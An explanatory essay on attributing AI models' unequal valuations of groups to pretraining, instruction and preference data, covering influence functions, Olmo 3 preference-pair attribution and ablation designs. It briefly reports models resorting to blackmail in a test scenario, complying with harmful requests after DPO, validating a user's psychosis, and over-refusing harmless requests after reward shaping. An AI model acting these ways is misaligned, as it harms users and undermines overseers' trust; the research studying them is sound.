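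Even two gradient-based methods, influence functions and plain gradient similarity, produced rankings with a negligible average correlation. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could use one method's scores to predict fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher. These results seem to conflict, since ordering 75% of pairs correctly corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.5. The likely explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative. Two rankings that agree on some queries and are reversed on others would pass the test and still have an average correlation near zero. In a study of valuations, a reversed ranking would identify the texts that most opposed a preference as its source.

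The agreement was also weaker on a general instruction-tuning mixture, the kind of data that matters most here. For one pair of gradient methods, the accuracy of these predictions fell to 56% on that mixture, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth recommend combining different kinds of information. Doing so at least lets a researcher discard examples that only one method ranks highly, though methods can share a fault, such as the preference for a matching format.

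### From example scores to training stages

Even if the scores for individual examples were accurate, adding them up by source wouldn't show how much of an asymmetry comes from pretraining, instruction data or preference annotation. In the model with ten examples, the six that save X have a total influence of 10 and the four that save Y have a total of −10, so the sum is zero. The scores sum to zero whenever training has minimised its loss, because weighting every example equally more heavily doesn't move the minimum. They therefore don't add up to the preference itself, though they can estimate what happens if one part of the data gains weight relative to the rest.

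The three kinds of data also enter training through different losses, and each stage has its own learning rate and number of steps. A score of 0.01 for a web page is therefore in different units from a score of 0.01 for a preference pair, and the formula cannot convert between them because it assumes that the final parameters minimise a single loss. With PPO, the annotated pairs affect the model only through the reward model, which would need its own attribution. Grosse and colleagues computed their scores on pretrained models, even when the behaviour came from a fine-tuned assistant, and left combining pretraining and fine-tuning to later work.

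An example's score also depends on when the researcher measures it. In DPO, a pair's gradient is proportional to

β · σ( −β · (Δ_now − Δ_start) )

where Δ is again the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start of DPO this factor is β/2. Once training has widened the scaled gap to 4, it is about 28 times smaller. The pairs that the model learned best could then look almost irrelevant at the final checkpoint.

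TracIn, an older method, avoids part of this problem by summing gradient products over many checkpoints, each weighted by the learning rate. This puts the training stages in more comparable units because it tracks how far each example moved the parameters. But TracIn requires the checkpoints, leaves out curvature and doesn't account for later training that undoes or strengthens an earlier change. TrackStar instead discards gradient magnitude by scaling all gradients to the same length. This improves its rankings considerably, but the scores no longer estimate a change in f, and their sum has no clear meaning.

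The formula can also underestimate the effect of removing a group of examples. In the ten-example model, it predicts that removing three of the six examples in which X is saved will lower θ by 0.5, but retraining lowers it by 0.69. If all six are removed, the predicted drop is 1.0, but the true drop has no limit because only examples in which Y is saved remain. Similarly, removing one of many similar documents changes little when the others have the same effect, so each document has a tiny score even if the group is decisive.

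When a researcher adds up millions of tiny scores, shared biases accumulate, while independent random errors largely cancel. Suppose 10 million documents each shift the log-odds by 0.0000001, for a total of 1. If every estimate had an independent random error ten times as large as the effect, the total would be off by only about 0.003. A shared bias half as large as the effect would put it off by 0.5. Approximate curvature, the tendency to score matching formats higher and the dilution of long documents all produce shared biases, which could easily differ between web pages and short chat answers.

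Removing the documents that data attribution ranks as most responsible for a behaviour can do little to reduce it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind a small model's toxicity. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. When the experimenters penalised small clusters of tokens instead, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. An asymmetry between groups may be harder to isolate, since no cluster of words marks it as clearly as an insult marks toxicity.

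### The cost of checking by retraining

The grammar study by Dai and colleagues, from October 2026, has one of the most thorough checks so far. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena, such as whether the pronoun in "noticed themselves" agrees with the right noun. They set aside the sentences that contain the phenomenon being tested, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the models.

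Removing sentences selected by influence scores reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss was 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions also reduced accuracy less than removing those selected by influence scores. Influence scores can therefore identify a group of texts that a behaviour depends on, even when keyword search would miss it.

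For most phenomena, more than 80% of the 60,000 most influential sentences did not contain it. If valuations work similarly, documents that compare the worth of nationalities would be only a small part of the relevant evidence. The parallel is imperfect, because many sentences share a structure without sharing a word, and sympathy towards a group has no obvious equivalent.

The check required 270 retrained models and took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so repeating the check with a model 100 times as large and 100 times as much text would take about 57 million GPU-hours. That model would still be trained on far less text than a current chat model. Dai and colleagues also caution that a successful check on a group of sentences doesn't mean the scores predict the size of the effect. Retraining after a few carefully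 chosen changes to the data takes less compute and doesn't require scores.

### What the scores are good for

Matlin and colleagues argue in a November 2026 position paper that attribution is most useful for suggesting properties of data that researchers can test on new text. In their account, an attribution score is evidence that an example contributed, under a stated definition of contribution. Reading the highest-scoring examples can suggest why they contributed, but several explanations may fit. Only a controlled change to the data shows whether acting on an explanation helps, and even a successful change doesn't prove the explanation right.

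If a researcher studying valuations found that many of the top-ranked documents were charity appeals, that would be a reason to try adding new charity appeals to the training text. Matlin and colleagues say their position would fail if such findings did no better than less compute-intensive ways of selecting data, given the same total compute. The same standard makes sense here. A classifier that finds texts about foreign aid needs very little compute, so attribution is worth the extra compute only if it leads to documents that nobody would have thought to look for.

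Outsiders can do none of this for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its training data or parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested attribution with less than full access to a model. A substitute model trained on the same data gave similar attribution scores if it was from the same architecture family, even if it was a different size. Substitutes with a mismatched architecture failed, even when trained to imitate the original's answers. All these experiments assumed access to the training data, since attribution needs candidate examples to score.

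The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but computing gradients requires the examples themselves. An outsider could train a substitute model on public web text and find the documents that make it favour one nationality, but this would not show why GPT-4o has the same preference, which it could have acquired from annotators' judgements that OpenAI never published. Olmo 3's candidate examples are public for every stage of training, and researchers have begun to trace its behaviour to individual preference pairs, using the model's activations instead of its gradients.

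## What attribution found in Olmo 3's preference data

Two research teams have tried to trace changes in a model's values or behaviour to the preference data of Olmo 3's Instruct models. Neither team compared social groups, but a study of unequal valuations would have to take similar steps.

The dataset, Dolci Instruct DPO, contains 259,922 pairs of answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that Ai2 started with "delta-learning" pairs, in which the chosen answer comes from a stronger model than the rejected one and nobody compares the two. Ai2 then added synthetic multi-turn conversations and pairs ranked by a GPT judge. If the stronger model in a delta-learning pair writes a disturbing story and the weaker one declines, the pair rewards writing the story. Any valuation of groups learned from delta-learning pairs would therefore come from the behavior of other models, and human annotators might not share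 it.

### Olmo's values at each stage

Sun and colleagues measured 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury", at five checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the longer account of their study, describes a test of 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values against each other without asking about them directly. For every query, Claude Opus 4 wrote example answers ranging from strongly opposed to each value (0) to strongly in favour (6). A language model judged where Olmo's answer fell on both scales. The value with the higher position won, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into one score per value.

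The scores changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, when safety-related values rose and then fell. The instruction data included examples written to make the model safer. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the scores, probably because it rewarded only tasks with checkable answers.

### Predicting the change before training

The researchers then tried to predict the effect of DPO without running it. Where influence functions use gradients, this method uses activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a text. For each preference pair, they took the activations for the chosen answer, subtracted those for the rejected one, and averaged the differences:

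d = average of ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

The researchers also derived a direction v_j for each value j from the test's example answers. The predicted change is the dot product d · v_j, which is large if chosen answers differ from rejected ones in much the same way as answers that express the value differ from answers that don't. They adapted this technique from Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, which studied why OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction.

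A single dot product is hard to interpret because a value's direction may have a generic component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore compared the predicted ranking of changes with the actual one. For DPO, the Spearman's rank correlation was 0.741. They also tried gradients and text embeddings. Activations worked better for DPO and embeddings for SFT. They call the results across all the models and datasets they tested "somewhat inconclusive".

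### Refusal behind many values

Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often. For some values, the answers that express them most strongly are usually refusals. A model can show respect for "intellectual property rights", for instance, by declining a request. When refusals become rarer, all these values fall together, so the correlation of 0.741 across 265 values may not show that the method can tell which values a dataset teaches.

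Let r be a direction for refusal, s_j the amount of it in the direction for value j, and u_j whatever remains:

v_j = s_j · r + u_j

d · v_j = s_j · (d · r) + d · u_j

If the preference data mostly discourage refusal, d · r is strongly negative and the first term dominates. The predicted ranking is then close to a list of values ordered from least to most related to refusal. If the model does refuse less, the actual changes follow a similar order. If the predicted and actual rankings each correlate with that list at 0.86 and have nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. The method would then appear to have made 265 successful predictions when it had correctly predicted only that refusals would fall.

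To reduce the problem, the researchers made a second test using only queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and example answers that contained no refusals. Changes in values still correlated with their connection to refusal, though less closely, so a more general tendency towards caution may link them. Refusal was also related to value rankings outside Olmo. Among 12 frontier models, the correlation was strongly positive for the Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

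### What a top-ranked example explains

After DPO, Olmo also began to validate a user's psychosis. When the researchers ranked the preference pairs by their contribution to this behaviour, the top pair rewarded answering over refusing, and the bottom pair rewarded refusing. The top pair seems to explain the behaviour, but *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* argues that every behaviour has a most influential example, and that finding it doesn't explain why the examples that discouraged the behaviour failed to prevent it. If the top pair for a valuation of nationalities rewarded a sympathetic answer about Nigeria, a researcher would still have to check how many pairs rewarded sympathy for Americans.

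The researchers also found that 1% of a dataset predicted value changes about as well as all of it, and they suggest that the signal is spread throughout the data. The result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because 1% of Dolci is still about 2,600 pairs, enough for a fairly precise average. Even if only one pair in twenty carried the signal, a random 1% sample would contain about 130 of them. The result does count against the possibility that a few dozen pairs account for the signal, since most 1% samples would include none of them.

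An average also leaves out how the model responds to the data. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers exactly reverses d, so the method predicts equal and opposite changes. In a test with 16,000 pairs, the swapped version, which rewarded safer answers, changed Olmo's values more than the original did, so strengthening a tendency the model already had was easier than reversing it.

In another case, the prediction had the wrong sign. Training on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset made Olmo less safe, even though the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the chosen answers being far less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. Similarly, if the chosen answers in a dataset show mild contempt for a group and the rejected ones show strong contempt, training on it could make a polite model's answers more contemptuous.

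### Harmful compliance and the pairs behind it

The second team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into about 65,000 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. They grouped the features into 814 clusters. Separately, they grouped the preference pairs into 512 clusters by which features appeared in either answer. For each combination, they asked whether the features appeared more often in chosen than in rejected answers:

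signal = average (chosen − rejected) inside the cluster of pairs − the same average outside it

Subtracting the outside average corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and so containing more features of every kind. The grouping does not depend on which answer won, because otherwise the test would only recover the difference used to form the groups. In its public viewer of the results, Goodfire also recalculates each signal separately on two halves of the data and treats it as likely noise if its sign differs between them.

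To test the predictions, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's instruction data and then on its preference data. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions specific to one kind of prompt explained 58%, and some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The 90% figure is impressive, but it comes from a fairly easy test. The team compared answers to prompts from the preference dataset and used the same features for the prediction and the measurement. A high score therefore shows that the model came to resemble the chosen answers on familiar prompts, but not that the method can predict how what the model learned carries over to questions outside the data, such as whose life to save.

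The tool found that some pairs reward compliance with harmful requests, which the dataset's makers presumably hadn't intended. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a lawless fictional world and tells the model to play a rogue AI that must find a dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Before training on the full dataset, a model refused to describe an illegal handgun modification for a thriller; afterward, it tried to comply.

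Bhalla and colleagues then ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the rejected answer expressed refusal than the chosen one. They measured this with a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They removed the top 5% of pairs and repeated DPO. In another run, they kept all the pairs but changed their weights, a method they call reward shaping.

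| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| After DPO without the top 5% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| After DPO with reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B after SFT | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
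| After DPO without the top 5% | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| After DPO with reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

In the 7B model, ordinary DPO raised the rate of harmful responses by only 1.2 percentage points because two large effects nearly cancelled. DPO without the top 5% of pairs cut the rate by more than half. On the log-odds scale, the other 95% of the data lowered the rate by about 0.8, and adding the top 5% raised it by about 0.9. A comparison of only the checkpoints before and after DPO would have shown a change of 0.1, which might have suggested that the preference data hardly mattered. A valuation of groups could likewise stay level through DPO even if parts of the preference data had large opposing effects on it.

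The result also shows that models can differ in which requests they refuse, not just in how often they refuse. Both filtered Olmo models gave fewer harmful responses than the SFT version and answered more harmless requests. If the removed pairs had only affected how often a model refuses, the two rates should have moved in the same direction.

The table reports only the best setting for each method, and the team tried removing 1%, 3% and 5% for the 7B model. The comparison is with DPO on all pairs, so it doesn't show what removing a random 5% would have done. Ai2 (2026) says that Goodfire traced only part of the regression to these examples. Still, the same removal cut harmful responses from 21.7% to 15.6% in a Llama 3.1 8B model, and from 19.7% to 5.0% in a 70B model trained on a different preference dataset.

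Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · (Δ_now − Δ_start) + λ · (s_chosen − s_rejected) )

Here s is the standardised refusal score of an answer, and λ is negative. The added term is positive when the chosen answer scores lower for refusal than the rejected one. The loss is then computed as if the model had already partly learned the preference, so the pair has less effect on training. With λ at −5 and a difference of one standard deviation, such a pair starts with about 1% of its usual weight. A pair that favours refusal by the same amount starts with almost double its usual weight. This reweighting nearly eliminated harmful responses from the 7B model, but the model also refused about a fifth of harmless requests.

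### Behaviours that survived the removal

The team had much less success with narrow behaviours. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the number of invented web links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer only reduced the number to 354.

A cluster of about 0.3% of the preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO raised the average score for this content from 3.26 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale. Training without the cluster still raised it to 3.91, so the model did not need these pairs to learn the behaviour, even though the pairs the tool had found matched it almost perfectly.

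Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the instruction data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour during SFT and that other preference pairs, only loosely related to these stories, amplified it. Unequal valuations of groups could arise the same way. If a model learned from instruction data to sympathise more with some nationalities, preference pairs that reward warmth in general might strengthen the difference, and removing every pair about Nigeria would change very little.

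### Applying the method to groups

Refusal could distort a comparison of groups even more directly than it distorts a ranking of values. Suppose a model picks group X over group Y 70% of the time when it answers, but refuses 80% of such questions before DPO and only 20% afterwards. As a share of all responses, the gap between choosing X and choosing Y grows from 8 to 32 percentage points, although the model's preference has not changed. The log-odds between the two answers stay the same, so they are the better measure.

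Uneven refusals cause a different error that log-odds do not fix. If a model refuses only when its answer would go against a minority group, every recorded choice involving that group will favor it. An overall refusal rate would not reveal this, so researchers need the rate for each pair of groups and each direction of the choice.

With these precautions, the projection that Sun and colleagues used for values could be adapted to groups. A researcher would write matched answers to the same prompts, one saving a member of X and the other a member of Y, with several names for each group and both orders of the options. Full sentences would suit this better than single letters, since preference data consist mostly of ordinary prose. The difference in average activations gives a direction for favouring X, from which the researcher can subtract the part that lies along refusal:

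g = average h(saves X) − average h(saves Y)

g′ = g − (g · r) · r

where r now has length 1. Each preference pair then gets a score:

score = ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ) · g′

The average score predicts which way DPO should shift the preference, and the individual scores show which pairs to read. The researcher should report results for g as well as g′, because if a model favours a group partly by refusing to speak against it, removing the refusal component also removes part of the real effect.

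As with values, the average for one direction would be hard to interpret by itself. For nationalities, the researcher could compute a direction for each country relative to Japan, rank the predicted changes, and compare them with the measured changes in log-odds from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint. The 11 countries in the original finding are too few for a precise test, because with only 10 changes to rank, unrelated rankings correlate more strongly than about ±0.65 5% of the time. A few dozen countries would be much better.

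Poverty might then confound the result, as refusal did for values, because a dataset that rewards concern for poor people could produce a good match even if the model learned nothing about particular nationalities. Comparing countries with similar incomes, such as Italy, France and Germany, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the prediction worked only between rich and poor countries, a developer would still know to look at answers about poverty.

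Feature clusters would also need careful interpretation. *Anatomy of Post-Training* includes an example of a cluster for texts about Judaism and Christianity, and the tool lists the subjects on which chosen answers contain more or less of that cluster. But an answer that says more about Christian worship does not necessarily place a higher value on Christians.

It would also make sense to test the method on a preference that researchers had planted. Bhalla and colleagues did this by writing mentions of goblins into about 5% of the instruction answers and 5% of the preference pairs. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of benchmark tasks. Researchers could plant a mild preference for one nationality in the same way and check whether the projection ranks the planted pairs near the top.

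Even if the projection worked, it could test only whether preference feedback or instruction data pushed a model towards one group. The method subtracts the activations for one answer from those for another. A preference pair provides both answers, and for instruction data Sun and colleagues subtracted the activations for the model's own answer from those for the example answer. A web page in the pretraining corpus has neither a rejected version nor a prompt that the model could answer differently, so the method has no comparable score for it.

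## Whether retraining without some of the data can separate the sources

Suppose a researcher suspects that charity appeals in the pretraining text lead a model to value Nigerian lives more highly than American ones. The direct test is ablation, in which the researcher retrains the model without the appeals, keeps everything else the same, and asks the same questions. This produces the model that would have existed without the appeals, so the researcher can measure the difference between its answers and the original model's.

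Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply this idea to whole training stages. They define the effect of a stage on some behaviour Y as

effect = Y(with the stage) − Y(without the stage)

Zhang and colleagues avoid training the second model by estimating it, using a linear approximation to follow each parameter update through the rest of training. The correlations between these estimates and real retraining were between 0.86 and 0.98 for a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned in three stages to detect toxic comments, and between 0.55 and 0.84 for an image classifier trained on celebrity faces. The bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps between the start of the stage and the end of training, so the estimate is least dependable for pretraining, the earliest stage. They leave open whether the method can be used on large models.

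Changing only the suspect part of a stage's data is a more useful experiment than skipping the whole stage. Skipping a stage would reveal little about how a model values groups, because a chat model without pretraining can't form a sentence and one without instruction data may not answer the question.

### The eight-run design

The researcher makes a neutral version of each kind of data. The neutral pretraining text replaces the charity appeals with ordinary articles about the same countries. The neutral instruction data keep the prompts but replace answers that show more sympathy for some nationalities. In the neutral preference data, the choice between two answers no longer depends on which group an answer mentions. The amount of data, its format and the training settings stay the same. Training one model on each combination of original and neutral data gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models.

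Each model then answers the forced-choice questions about lives. The researcher should record the utility gap between two countries, because contributions can add up on that scale but not in the exchange rate. The average effect of the pretraining text is

(mean gap in the four models with the original text) − (mean gap in the four with the neutral text)

and the same calculation works for the other two sources. The design also shows whether the effect of one source depends on another, which removing one source at a time from the finished recipe can't do.

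Two models trained on identical data still differ because the order of the training examples and some initial values are random. If the standard deviation between such runs is s, the average effect of one source has a standard error of s/√2. An interaction, meaning the change in one source's effect when another source changes, has a standard error twice as large, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs.

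Liu and colleagues measured this variation by repeating part of their survey-opinion experiment with three seeds. The share of answers that sided with Democrats typically varied by 1 to 8 percentage points between seeds, depending on the model and training method. At the upper end of that range, one set of eight runs would measure an average effect with a standard error of more than 5 points, and three sets would reduce it to about 3. In the matched pairs from the hiring study, post-training raised the rate at which models chose the woman by only 2.6 points. A hiring test may be less noisy, but a single set of runs could easily miss an effect of that size.

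The eight models need only two pretraining runs. These can supply four instruction-tuned models, two from each run, and each of the four can go through two versions of preference optimisation, which makes eight runs at the last stage. Running the full design three times takes 6 pretraining runs, 12 instruction-tuning runs and 24 preference-optimisation runs. A team short of compute might repeat only the later stages, but every comparison between the pretraining texts would then rest on one pretraining run per text. More fine-tuning seeds could not show whether a second pretraining run on the same text would have turned out differently.

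### Two toy cases and the division of blame

An example with two sources shows most easily why all the combinations are needed. Suppose the utility gap in the original model is 3, and both the pretraining text and the instruction data could contribute to it.

| | Both original | Neutral pretraining text | Neutral instruction data | Both neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source suffices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
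| Both sources are needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a researcher who neutralises one source at a time sees no change and could conclude that neither source matters. In the second, neutralising either source removes the whole gap, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to 6, twice the actual gap.

No unique fact about the model settles how much of the gap "comes from" each source in these cases. A convention can assign shares, however. The most common one is the Shapley value from game theory, which removes the sources one after another, records the drop at each step, and averages over every possible order:

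share of a source = average over all orders of (gap just before its removal − gap just after)

Two sources can be removed in two orders. If either source alone is enough to produce the effect, the first removal changes nothing and the second reduces the effect by 3. If both are needed, the first removal reduces it by 3 and the second changes nothing. In both cases, each source's average over the two orders is 1.5.

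An invented set of results for the full design shows what happens with three sources. Here either the pretraining text or the instruction data can supply a leaning, and preference feedback triples whatever leaning it finds:

| Pretraining text | Instruction data | Preference data | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| Original | Neutral | Neutral | 1 |
| Neutral | Original | Neutral | 1 |
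| Neutral | Neutral | Original | 0 |
| Original | Original | Neutral | 1 |
| Original | Neutral | Original | 3 |
| Neutral | Original | Original | 3 |
| Original | Original | Original | 3 |

If the researcher removes the pretraining leaning first, then the instruction data's, then the preference data's, the gap drops by 0, 3 and 0, so all of it is attributed to the instruction data. Reversing the first two steps attributes all of it to the pretraining text. Averaging over the six orders attributes about 0.83 each to the pretraining text and the instruction data and 1.33 to the preference data, even though the preference data produce no gap on their own.

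Shares like these can mislead a developer. The two toy cases have identical shares but require different remedies. When both sources are needed to produce the unequal valuation, fixing whichever is easier to fix is enough, but when either suffices, the developer has to fix both. The shares also depend on how the researcher counts sources. Suppose either source suffices, and the researcher splits pretraining into web pages and books, each sufficient by itself. Pretraining now counts as two of three equal sources, and its share rises from 1.5 to 2. It is better to publish the whole table, with the shares as a summary at most.

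### Changing the mixture of opinions

Nobody appears to have run the eight-model experiment on valuations of groups. In the closest published design that includes base models, Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between OLMo and T5. They considered pretraining one model on different corpora but called it "costly and unrealistic". They only partly reproduced existing recipes. Their models' bias scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch probably arose because their fine-tuning method used less compute and because they cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000.

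The closest post-training experiment is by Liu and colleagues, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They trained three base models on eleven mixtures of two groups' survey answers, with the groups defined by party, education or religion. The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In the main experiment, the stages before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage's data was slanted toward one group.

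GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. In this study, the model wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers picked a group at random, with probability equal to its share of the mixture, and rewarded the answers that matched that group's majority answer. They then subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. If all eight answers choose the same option, their rewards barely differ and the model learns little about which option to pick.

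Let p be one group's share of the examples and a its share of the model's answers, counting only answers that match either group's majority. The amplification is

a − p if p is above 0.5, and p − a if p is below 0.5

The score is positive when the model is more one-sided than its data. The table averages the published scores, in percentage points, over the three models and three ways of defining groups. The highest possible average is 25.

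| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On the questions that the training covered, SFT and DPO produced more than 60% of the maximum possible amplification. The SFT result seems to contradict its objective, which should make the model's probability for each answer match that answer's share of the examples. Part of the explanation is that the scoring counts only the most probable option, so a model that gives the Democratic answer 60% probability on every question agrees with Democrats 100% of the time. When Liu and colleagues compared full probability distributions instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear. A study of choices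 between lives should therefore record probabilities as well as the favoured option. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training mixture.

After DPO, the models already answered with high confidence, which probably left GRPO with few differing answers to learn from, so its low scores don't mean that it produces neutral models. Training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO also preserved old preferences best. Each base model had eleven starting versions with different party leanings. No mixture in the final stage could return four of the Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions to an even split. Swapping the order of DPO and GRPO cut the failures from eight to zero for OLMo but raised them from five to seven for Qwen. Any effect of preference feedback found in an eight-run experiment would therefore apply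 only to the algorithm used and its place in the training order.

Models with the same final leaning could also differ in how much that leaning depended on the last stage of training. The researchers halved the change in parameters from that stage, a partial ablation that needs no retraining. In two-stage Llama models that had favoured Democrats from the start, only 1% of the answers matching Democrats flipped to the Republican answer. In models that SFT had made lean Republican and a later stage had made lean Democratic, 59% flipped.

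In a robustness check, reversing the order of the numbered answer options usually reversed the direction in which agreement changed with the mixture, so these models seem to have learned partly to prefer high or low numbers. On a survey scale, such numbers often go with strong or weak opinions. For religion, one group's majority answer had the higher number on 67% of the training questions. Some of the apparent spread of opinions to questions not covered in training could therefore be a preference for certain numbers. An experiment on how models value lives would have to randomise the order of the options in both training and testing.

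The study also can't show what pretraining contributed. Before SFT, the base models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content, so Liu and colleagues did not treat those answers as preferences.

### When filtering fails to remove a trait

Ablation rests on the assumption that removing the responsible examples will weaken the behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that this assumption often fails for Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The team studied three traits: expressing distress when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

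The team considered seven explanations. Some examples may show a trait too mildly for a filter to catch. A student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher may pick up the teacher's traits from unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. The model may infer what kind of assistant would write the remaining examples and take on the rest of that character, which it may have learned either in pretraining or from the SFT data. The prompts may not cover the relevant situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, or the presence of certain prompts may itself cause odd generalisation. Pretraining may also have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would change it.

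To narrow these down, the team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's instruction data and varied which model wrote the answers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which were written by two other companies' reasoning models. The distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers, so even within one model, the three traits did not share a single source.

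Next, the team looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date, and in 540 one of them involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for the date prompts and Olmo's for everything else produced the date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. Doing the same with the role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail. But dropping either set of prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect.

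This looks like the toy case in which either source is enough on its own. After the date prompts are removed, the other 9,266 answers still teach the trait, perhaps through milder examples or because they suggest the same character. Swapping works because it both removes Gemini's answers and adds examples of a model behaving differently. A successful swap shows that 5% to 7% of the data can override the rest, but not that the trait came only from that part.

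The eight-run design has the same weakness, because its result depends on what the neutral data contain. Articles that treat every nationality alike may teach the model to be even-handed, while a corpus that just lacks charity appeals may change nothing. A careful experiment would include both. If only the even-handed articles correct the preference, the developer has a remedy but still doesn't know where the preference came from.

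### Changing the pretraining text

Experiments that change pretraining text while keeping later training fixed go back at least to 2023. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of the older models RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They scored the models on a political compass with scales from −10 to 10. The left-leaning Reddit corpus moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on social issues, but most of the shifts were small, and training for longer or on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

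Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its altered versions on the same examples of hate speech, a test that comes close to measuring unequal treatment of groups. In detecting hate speech against Black people, the versions with extra left-leaning text scored 89.9 and 89.8, and those with extra right-leaning text scored 88.8 and 88.0. For hate speech against white people, the left-leaning versions scored 86.2 and 85.1, and the right-leaning ones 86.4 and 86.9. The differences are small and not entirely consistent. For instance, the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text was the worst at detecting hate speech against men. The researchers had removed potentially hateful posts from the corpora beforehand, so the differences came from fairly ordinary writing that a slur filter would leave in place.

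*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch instead of continuing to pretrain existing ones. It used two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents, judging their content by a written constitution. These comments added only 0.55% to the text. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, another only in its final phase, and a third in both. A fourth was trained without the comments, and a fifth without either the comments or the documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. All five then received the same instruction tuning.

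In the ablation, the researchers left the harmful documents in the training batches but excluded them from the loss, so the filtered and unaltered models processed the same text in the same order and only the learning signal differed. When the researchers inferred value priorities from choices in moral dilemmas, Learning and Creativity ranked highest for both models. Truthfulness and Justice ranked highest for the models trained on the comments from the start, so adding a small amount of text changed the values far more than removing a larger amount did. At the larger size, the model trained on the comments only during normal pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unaltered model. Adding the comments only in the final phase had no such effect.

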